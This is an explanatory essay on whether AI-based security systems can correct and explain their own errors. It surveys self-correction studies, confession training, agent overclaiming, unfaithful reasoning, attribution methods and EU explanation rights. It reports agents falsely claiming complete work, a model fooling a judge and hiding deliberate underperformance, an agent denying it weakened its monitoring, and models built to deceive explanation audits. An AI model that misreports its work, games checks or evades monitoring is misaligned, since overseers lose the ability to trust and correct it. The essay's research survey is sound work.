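### Correction by reflection alone

Language models could in principle check their decisions more flexibly than ordinary software, but in 2023 they often made their answers worse by reviewing them without outside help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, look for problems in their answers and then answer again. On school maths problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. It got 97.5% when the researchers used the answer key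 to stop it from reviewing answers that were already right.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. Asking a model to look for problems can also push it towards a different answer. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 76% to 38% after it reviewed its answers once, probably because the wrong options often seemed relevant too.

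Those models are now old, but a more recent comparison found much the same. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, then let them revise their answers. People's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. None of five older models did significantly better on these questions by revising an answer than by answering again from scratch. The older models could detect some of their mistakes, since they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but they often replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one.

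Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) got better results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. Reviewing helped most on logic puzzles in which the model had to choose "true" or "false" for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, and reviewing removed about 66% of the errors on average. Reviewing also improved the models' combined results on the study's other tests, although some models changed up to 13% of all their answers from right to wrong. They didn't test whether a second attempt without a review would have helped as much.

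For security, this suggests that a model could find some of its own errors by comparing permissions with a written policy. For example, it might find that it had given a contractor access beyond the end of a contract. An ordinary program could often do that too. But there is no similar rule for checking whether the person who typed the right password owns the account.

Whether a model corrects an error also depends on where the error appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models on the same errors, placed once in a user's message and once in the model's own answer. On average, the models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error seemed to be their own. Training on about 5,300 examples of corrections removed most of this gap, as did adding the word "Wait" after the error.

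Tsui had planted those errors, however. When Tsui showed models errors they had really made, as if they came from a user, the models caught only about 4–11% of them. Giving each decision to the model again as if somebody else had made it would therefore probably miss most errors. The 14 models weren't *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, but *FoE* (2026) found that reasoning models also remove very few of their errors through reflection. Even after a hint that something was wrong, they sometimes refused to correct it or made a "fake correction".

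### Correction from new evidence

The most useful recent experiment comes from programming, where tests can show whether a correction worked. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten AI agents on 280 series of 20 programming requests. Each request built on the code the agent had already written. The researchers ran hidden tests after every request but didn't tell the agents the results.

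The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of the series of requests ended with code that passed every test. Agents usually submitted their work once it passed tests they had written themselves, and those tests often missed the mistake. When models reviewed the finished code without knowing who had written it, they judged correctly whether it worked only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

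A very small amount of outside evidence helped agents correct their errors. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. This raised the share of completed series from 51% to 59%. In separate tests, agents repaired a tenth to a third of their failures after this message, and a quarter to a half when they also learned which test had failed. But the repairs also increased the share of series in which something that had worked stopped working, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model.

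Undiscovered mistakes also caused further ones, since requests that built on faulty code failed about twice as often. Security software can have the same problem. If it wrongly records a thief's laptop as a trusted device, it will be less likely to flag that laptop's next sign-in.

Tao and colleagues also tested telling models only whether each answer was right, which made all five older models 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points more accurate than reflection alone did. Much of the gain came from the models not changing right answers. They corrected only 17–41% of the answers they were told were wrong, while guessing among the other three options would have corrected 33%.

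Most access decisions are easier to correct than answers to these questions, because if "allow" was wrong, the only alternative is to refuse. But a security system usually has nobody to tell it that "allow" was wrong, so its designers will probably gain more from better audits than from having the system reflect for longer.

### Models that report their own failings

A model that can't correct an error might still be able to report it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 to do this. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. Another model scores the confession for honesty, and admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty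 via Confessions* reports that the researchers added this step to 25% of the training.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of runs on average. That figure counts all runs, including those with no violation, so the model failed to admit a larger share of its violations. For example, if it had broken instructions in 20% of runs, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

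Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confession training works because admitting a violation is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie. They point to an experiment in which a model had to write sentences of set lengths for a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by adding false word counts after its sentences. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its violations. The method didn't improve every result. After training, the model was less likely to fully admit that it had underperformed on purpose, though in most of these cases it did admit giving wrong answers.

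The main weakness for security is that the model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. According to OpenAI, almost all the missing confessions came from unclear instructions or unnoticed mistakes. Security software that mistakes a thief for an employee usually hasn't cheated or ignored an instruction, so an honest confession would report that everything was fine. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out problems that people didn't think to ask about.

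Related methods have similar limits. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that models trained to admit mistakes also became more likely to reveal hidden goals, but only goals they could put into words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an add-on to report honestly and keeps it inactive while the model does its main work. This prevents the honesty training from changing how the model works, but the add-on may still miss errors.

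Ordinary agents' reports are often misleading. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing collections of files, using logs to check which files they had opened. In 68% of the runs, the agent hadn't opened every file. In 80% of these reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. After a break-in, an agent like this might report that it had checked all 200 administrator accounts when it had checked only 120.

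An agent's admission of failure is probably more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, but none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Agents can also make false claims about safety controls. In October 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had falsely denied weakening its monitoring.

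A company can check the result directly instead of relying on these reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation to tie reports to the commands an agent ran, the changes it made and the actual state of the system. For example, if an agent reports that it has ended a thief's session, a separate program should check whether the session is still open.

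### Checking by a second system

Another way to find errors is to have a second system make the same decision. If each system is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about one in 10,000 cases. They would disagree in about 2% of cases, and people could examine those.

Independence is unlikely, however, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 2% of cases are hard, and each system gets half of those wrong and all the easy ones right. Each is still wrong 1% of the time, but both are now wrong in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 of cases, or 50 in 10,000, even though neither influences the other.

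In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all used the same specification but worked separately. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million test cases.

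Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the test cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed. Some students had made the same geometry mistake, such as overlooking one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs, and that using several versions could still improve reliability, though by less than a calculation assuming independent failures suggests.

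Language models seem to share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it often accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

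These percentages don't show how often two security systems would miss the same attack. When the only options are "allow" and "refuse", two systems that are both wrong always agree, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong. Cuadron and Gupta offer better evidence. All ten agents failed on their first attempt at 16% of the series, or about 45 of the 280. If the agents' failures were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

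Copies of one model are an even weaker check. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate maths problems for two rounds, producing nine answers per problem, and the copies got 83.0% of the problems right. Taking the most common of nine separate answers got 88.2% right.

Like a human supervisor, a second system is more useful if it has independent evidence. If one model judges a sign-in from the device and location, another model with the same data will probably miss the same thief. A simple program that checks badge records might catch a thief who signs in from Lisbon ten minutes after the employee entered the office in Leeds. The two sources of evidence should also fail separately, which they wouldn't if both relied on the same outdated staff list.

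### Testing self-correction in a live security system

A convincing test would plant known errors among real decisions and measure whether the system found and repaired them. Testers could create accounts for fictional employees and give some excessive permissions or suspend others without cause. They would keep a list of these errors where the system couldn't read it, much as Smyth and colleagues kept a register of planted defects.

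The testers would later supply new evidence for a random half of the errors, such as a message from the fictional employee denying a sign-in, while the system could only reconsider what it already had for the rest. Comparing the two halves would show how much the system could correct without new evidence. A third group of accounts should use a simple rule instead of the AI, such as cancelling every new permission after 30 days unless a manager renews it. If the AI does no better than that rule, the company doesn't need it for this job.

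If the system caught all 300 planted errors and reversed none of 30,000 good decisions, the 3/*n* rule would imply, with about 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1% of errors and wrongly reverses fewer than 1 in 10,000 good decisions. The test should last through at least one retraining, and some testers should send false complaints to see whether this makes the next version more lenient.

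Testers should count an error as corrected only when its effects are gone, and check this themselves instead of relying on the system's report. They should also record how long each correction took. A day may be soon enough to remove an unused permission, but some thieves copy a company's files within five minutes.

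## Whether a system can explain its errors

To prevent another wrong decision, somebody has to work out what caused the first one, as well as find and reverse it. Software can often show which inputs led to a decision, but not whether those inputs were true. The reasons a language model writes usually help somewhat in predicting what it will do next, but they can leave out what determined its decision.

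Suppose an accountant signs in from a hotel on a new work laptop, using the right password. The software gives the sign-in a risk score of 80 out of 100 and refuses it because the company's limit is 70. The error happened because the IT department issued the laptop that morning but forgot to add it to the list of company devices.

### Four explanations of one refused login

A *rule trace* lists the rules that the software applied and the facts it applied them to. For the accountant, it might read "Device on company list: no. Risk score: 80. Limit: 70. Refuse." This record is exact, and anyone who knew about the new laptop would spot the mistake immediately. But it doesn't show how the model calculated the risk score of 80.

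*Feature attribution* divides the score among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, borrows a formula from game theory for sharing a payment fairly among players. Suppose the score depends only on the device and the location, with these invented values:

| | Usual location | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Known device | 10 | 20 |
| Unknown device | 40 | 80 |

SHAP divides the 70-point difference between a score of 10 and a score of 80 between the two inputs that changed, the device and the location. If the device changes first, it adds 30 points, and changing the location to the hotel then adds 40. If the location changes first, it adds 10 points, and the device then adds 60. SHAP averages the two orders, so the device gets (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 points and the location gets (40 + 10) / 2 = 25. With 20 inputs, the software would have to score about a million combinations, so it usually estimates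 the result from a sample of them.

Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the login, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the scores, such as *a* + *b* × device + *c* × location. It chooses the numbers that minimise the sum of

weight × (model's score − formula's score)²,

where copies that closely resemble the original login get more weight. The sizes of *b* and *c* are the explanation.

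Both methods would help an investigator by pointing to the device, but neither would show that the device list was out of date. They also hide the effect of the unknown device and the hotel occurring together. Separately, the device adds 30 points and the hotel adds 10, which would give a score of only 50. The combination adds the other 30 points.

A *counterfactual* describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. The software would have granted access if the laptop had been on the company list, which would have made the score 20, or if the accountant had signed in from the office, which would have made it 40. Both counterfactuals are true, but only the first leads to the cause. A system that gave only the second would send the accountant back to the office unnecessarily.

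Finally, a language model might write "Refused because an unrecognised device in an unusual place may mean a stolen password." This is the easiest explanation to read, but the model could have written the same sentence if something else had decided the case, such as the accountant's name. In one of Zisad's examples, the model refuses a request to grade homework whose file name suggests it has had two reviews. The stated reason is "Need at least 2 reviews before grading". The model may have miscounted, or the file name may be misleading. The reason doesn't help to show which, because it includes the rule but not the number of reviews, which a rule trace would include.

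### Attribution methods on security software

An explanation is *faithful* if it states what actually produced the decision. Researchers can test whether a feature attribution is faithful by removing the inputs it ranks highest and measuring how far the model's score falls. If the score hardly changes, those inputs can't have mattered much.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explanation methods on four neural networks that detected malicious Android apps, malicious PDF files and flaws in program code. The two best methods use the network's internal calculations. LIME and SHAP, which use only its inputs and outputs, generally did worse. When they were run again on the same case, fewer than half of the top-ranked inputs stayed the same on average, so an analyst who checked twice why an app was blocked could get two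 mostly different lists.

Repeatable explanations can still be wrong. To explain a decision about network traffic, LIME may test the model on invented traffic that couldn't exist, and the model's scores for such cases reveal little about how it treats real ones. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of LIME restricted to traffic that obeyed a set of network rules. In six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, ordinary LIME was perfectly repeatable, with a score of 1.0, while the restricted version averaged 0.575 on the same six. The measure of faithfulness changed sign in five of the 12. The restricted version also chose its examples differently, so impossible traffic may not explain the whole change.

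*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares SHAP with a logic-based method that finds a minimal set of inputs behind a decision. The logic-based explanations were more stable, and SHAP sometimes missed inputs important to the attack. According to the paper, this could lead a security team to waste time on irrelevant countermeasures.

Attribution is probably most useful for finding the causes of errors when engineers examine many decisions together. Warnecke and colleagues found that the PDF detector relied heavily on whether a file contained JavaScript, a programming language that can run inside documents. In the detector's data, 88% of malicious files contained JavaScript, but only 6% of harmless ones did. Relying on JavaScript could lead the detector to block a harmless interactive form or miss an attack that doesn't use it. An explanation of one blocked form would show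 only that JavaScript counted against it.

### Changing the factor that an explanation names

Researchers can test the reasons a language model gives in a similar way. If a model says it refused the accountant's request because the device was unknown, they can submit the same request from a known device. If the model still refuses, the stated reason wasn't enough to explain the decision.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) used questions about films and people to test whether addressing a model's stated reason for rejecting an answer would change its choice. One model rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death and asked again, the model switched to that film. To check whether the sentence's content mattered, Rastogi also tried adding an irrelevant sentence of about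 the same length.

With three small models, in cases where only the missing fact or only the irrelevant sentence made the model switch, the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often. Three other models showed no clear difference, although there may have been too few cases to find one. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing. A security system could check for such errors automatically by comparing each stated reason with the request.

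A model can also write its own counterfactual. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to classify a text and then edit it just enough to change their own answer. They gave the edited text back to the model to check whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers told models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits more closely matched human judgements of what mattered but changed the models' answers less often, which made the explanations more convincing but less faithful. A security system can run the same check before it shows anyone a counterfactual by submitting the altered request to the same model.

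These tests examine one explanation at a time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether explanations help somebody predict the model's other decisions. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed only in age. Another model saw the decision on one case and predicted the decision on the other, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation removes:

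(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the share of errors removed is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own decisions were also more useful than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasoning that outsiders lack.

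This is good evidence that the explanations help predict what a model will do, but at least 63% of the wrong predictions remained. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it wouldn't take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A company that relied on such an explanation to predict whom its login software would refuse next would make the same kind of mistake.

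### Planting a factor

In the other main test, researchers add information that should be irrelevant, select the cases in which it changes the system's decision, and check whether the system's explanation mentions it. They know the added information is part of the true cause in these cases because the decision changed when they added it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tried to steer GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 toward particular answers, either by giving them example questions whose right answer was always option A or by suggesting an answer in the question. The models often gave the answer they were steered toward and made up other reasons for it. Their accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned what had influenced the answer.

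In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of planted hint to test whether models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and in 70% of those the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. Rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. Part of the improvement since 2025 comes from the method, because the same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored higher this time, at 75%. Young's hints were more explicit, and a different judge decided what counted as an acknowledgement. A second way of grading the same answers gave 83% overall.

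The models' explanations mentioned the hint 79% of the time when it was a stolen answer key, but only 54% of the time when it was a professor's opinion. This difference is worrying for access control, where an attacker might add "the head of IT has approved this" to a request. The model might grant access because of that sentence and then produce a legitimate-sounding explanation that omits it.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for relevant words, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of what influenced them. But the instructions asked only for the choice of one answer, which may be why the models didn't explain it. Either way, a company that keeps only the final answer will lose much of the evidence about what influenced the decision.

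Training can make explanations more faithful. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and rewarded two small models for mentioning the words that changed their answers and omitting those that didn't. They measured the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and whether the model mentioned it, so a model that mentioned every word would score zero. Training raised the score from near zero to as much as 0.66, and it was about as high on unfamiliar kinds of questions. But training on inserted words did little to make the models mention when a user's opinion had influenced them, so a model trained to report one kind of manipulation may not report another.

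*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current tests don't suit language models, which can give different answers to the same question. When testers alter a request, the decision might change by chance rather than because of the alteration, and asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Testers can partly address this by submitting each request many times, with and without the alteration, but they still learn nothing about influences they didn't think to test.

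### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on this kind of explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation must sometimes disagree with the model it explains, because otherwise people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are.

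Rudin would use models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points system. She says these are often as accurate as opaque models when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions. Many access decisions use similar data, such as the time of day and the user's device and job. A program that applied the seven written rules of Zisad's homework system, for example, could give an exact reason for every refusal.

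The usual reply is that other decisions start from raw data. Nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises a face from its pixels, and one of the Android detectors that Warnecke and colleagues studied processes program code with up to 520,000 instructions. A readable model would probably make more errors on these tasks. Bad data can also cause errors in a readable model, as the accountant's refusal shows, although the bad data is easier to find there.

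These positions are compatible if a company uses an opaque model only where it needs one. A neural network could compare two faces and produce a score, and readable rules could then determine how the system responds. Investigators would have an exact explanation for everything except how the network produced the score.

### Reviewers who read explanations

Even a faithful explanation helps a reviewer only if it leads to better decisions. An explanation can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer, which adds to automation bias.

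Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four kinds of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts that came with an AI's recommendation, four alerts for each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
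| Confidence level | 65% | 18.4 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 19% |
| Confidence level, with written reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 23% |

Counterfactuals took the longest and required the most mental effort, but people did better with them than with written reasons alone. People read written reasons quickly, and novices tended to trust them too much.

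The study recorded only 96 decisions for each kind of explanation. The gap between 78% and 82% amounts to about four decisions and wasn't statistically significant. No group worked without an explanation, so the results can't show that any of the four kinds is better than none. Rajhans also doesn't report results separately for the alerts the AI got wrong. People may have scored higher with some explanations because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

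Other evidence suggests that written reasons often persuade people. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which explanations supporting the AI's answer made people rely on it too much, because they believed plausible text without checking it closely. In the ETH Zurich study of phone permissions, many people who had disagreed with the model changed their minds after reading its reasons, though some of them may have been right to. The analysts in Bono's phishing experiment saw a plausible explanation beside each planted error, and nearly half missed the attack.

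A better test would show reviewers the same verdicts with and without explanations, and include enough wrong verdicts to analyse separately. A useful explanation should make reviewers agree more often with right verdicts and less often with wrong ones. If they agree more often with both, the explanation is only persuading them.

Designers can also build tools that present evidence without recommending an answer. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes one such tool, which gives analysts the evidence for and against each type of attack. For the accountant's login, it might list the unknown device and the hotel as evidence of an attack and the correct password as evidence against one. An analyst would still have to check the device, but wouldn't start by reading that the password was stolen.

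### The legal right to an explanation

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The main case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer too low. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed little more than the score and a statement that it had given certain personal data equal weight.

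The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an expert appointed by a Vienna court thought this required the customer's data, the mathematical formula and the value the firm had assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could check the information.

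The EU court took a more practical view, requiring the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Giving them the algorithm alone isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual. If a language model gave a clear, plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision, its explanation wouldn't meet the "actually applied" standard.

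The AI Act adds a narrower right in Article 86. People can ask for an explanation when a company or public body uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers the uses listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If the face-recognition gate at a power station counts as a safety component of critical infrastructure, an employee it refuses has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

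The right was originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The EU has since postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, and it isn't clear how much people can use the right before then.

The accountant probably has no right to an explanation under either law, because a refusal that the help desk can fix in 15 minutes is unlikely to count as a significant effect.

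### What an explanation teaches an attacker

A good counterfactual explanation tells an honest user how to get in, but a thief can use it too. Warnecke and colleagues learned from their explanations that an attacker could evade the PDF detector by avoiding JavaScript or disguising it.

Attackers can also learn a system's limits by trial and error, but this takes longer. Suppose software blocks any account that downloads more than a secret limit of between 1 and 1,000 files in an hour. A thief who learns only whether each attempt succeeded can halve the range with each one and find the limit in about ten attempts, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The thief also risks getting caught with each failure. An explanation such as "fewer than 300 downloads would have been allowed" reveals nearly as much about the limit after one attempt.

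The danger of revealing a factor depends on how hard it is to fake. A thief who learns that the company requires a registered laptop still has to steal one, but a thief who learns that sign-ins after 10 p.m. look suspicious only has to wait until morning. Companies can therefore be more open about factors that are hard to fake, and should rely on those more anyway.

A company can also use secrecy to avoid admitting mistakes. Austrian law generally denied people access to their information if this would reveal a trade secret. The EU court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A detection threshold might well qualify as a trade secret, since it is valuable partly because it is secret.

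A company could also build a model to deceive auditors. Warnecke and colleagues describe a published attack in which a biased model detects the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP create and treats them differently from real cases, so the explanation doesn't show the bias. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that restricting the explanation method to valid inputs prevents one version of this attack. If two models respond identically to every valid input, and the method uses only valid inputs and the same random choices, it must give both models the same explanation. A model's behaviour on impossible inputs therefore can't affect its explanation, but the model could still treat unusual but possible inputs differently.

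### Different detail for different people

Companies can reduce the conflict by giving each person only the detail they need and confirming who they are first. This is one possible arrangement:

| Who is asking | What they get |
|---|---|
| Someone at the login screen | A notice that the sign-in failed, a reference number and a way to reach the help desk |
| The account's owner, after proving their identity | Which of their data counted against them, what would have changed the decision and how to contest it |
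| The analyst or engineer who operates the system | Every input and its source, the score, the threshold, the attributions and the version of the model |
| An auditor, under a duty of confidentiality | Records of all decisions, and the ability to rerun them with altered inputs |

Rajhans also suggests giving security staff different explanations depending on their experience. Trainees would see written reasons first and could ask for a counterfactual. Senior analysts would start with a confidence level and a counterfactual, and could then open the attributions. Rajhans didn't test these combinations, and showing trainees written reasons first seems unwise because novices in the same study trusted such reasons too much. A counterfactual or the original evidence would probably be a safer starting point.

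The accountant's login screen would show only a reference number, which wouldn't help a thief. The accountant would call the help desk, which would confirm their identity through a manager and explain that the software didn't recognise the laptop. An IT worker would then open the full record, find that the laptop isn't on the company list, and compare this with the form the accountant signed that morning. The explanation would only show the worker where to look, and the form would show the cause of the error.

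An auditor might later find that, of the 40 laptops issued that month, the software had refused 31 on their first day. Each refusal would look reasonable in its own record, because the laptop was missing from the list. Together, the refusals would show that the IT department should register laptops before handing them out.
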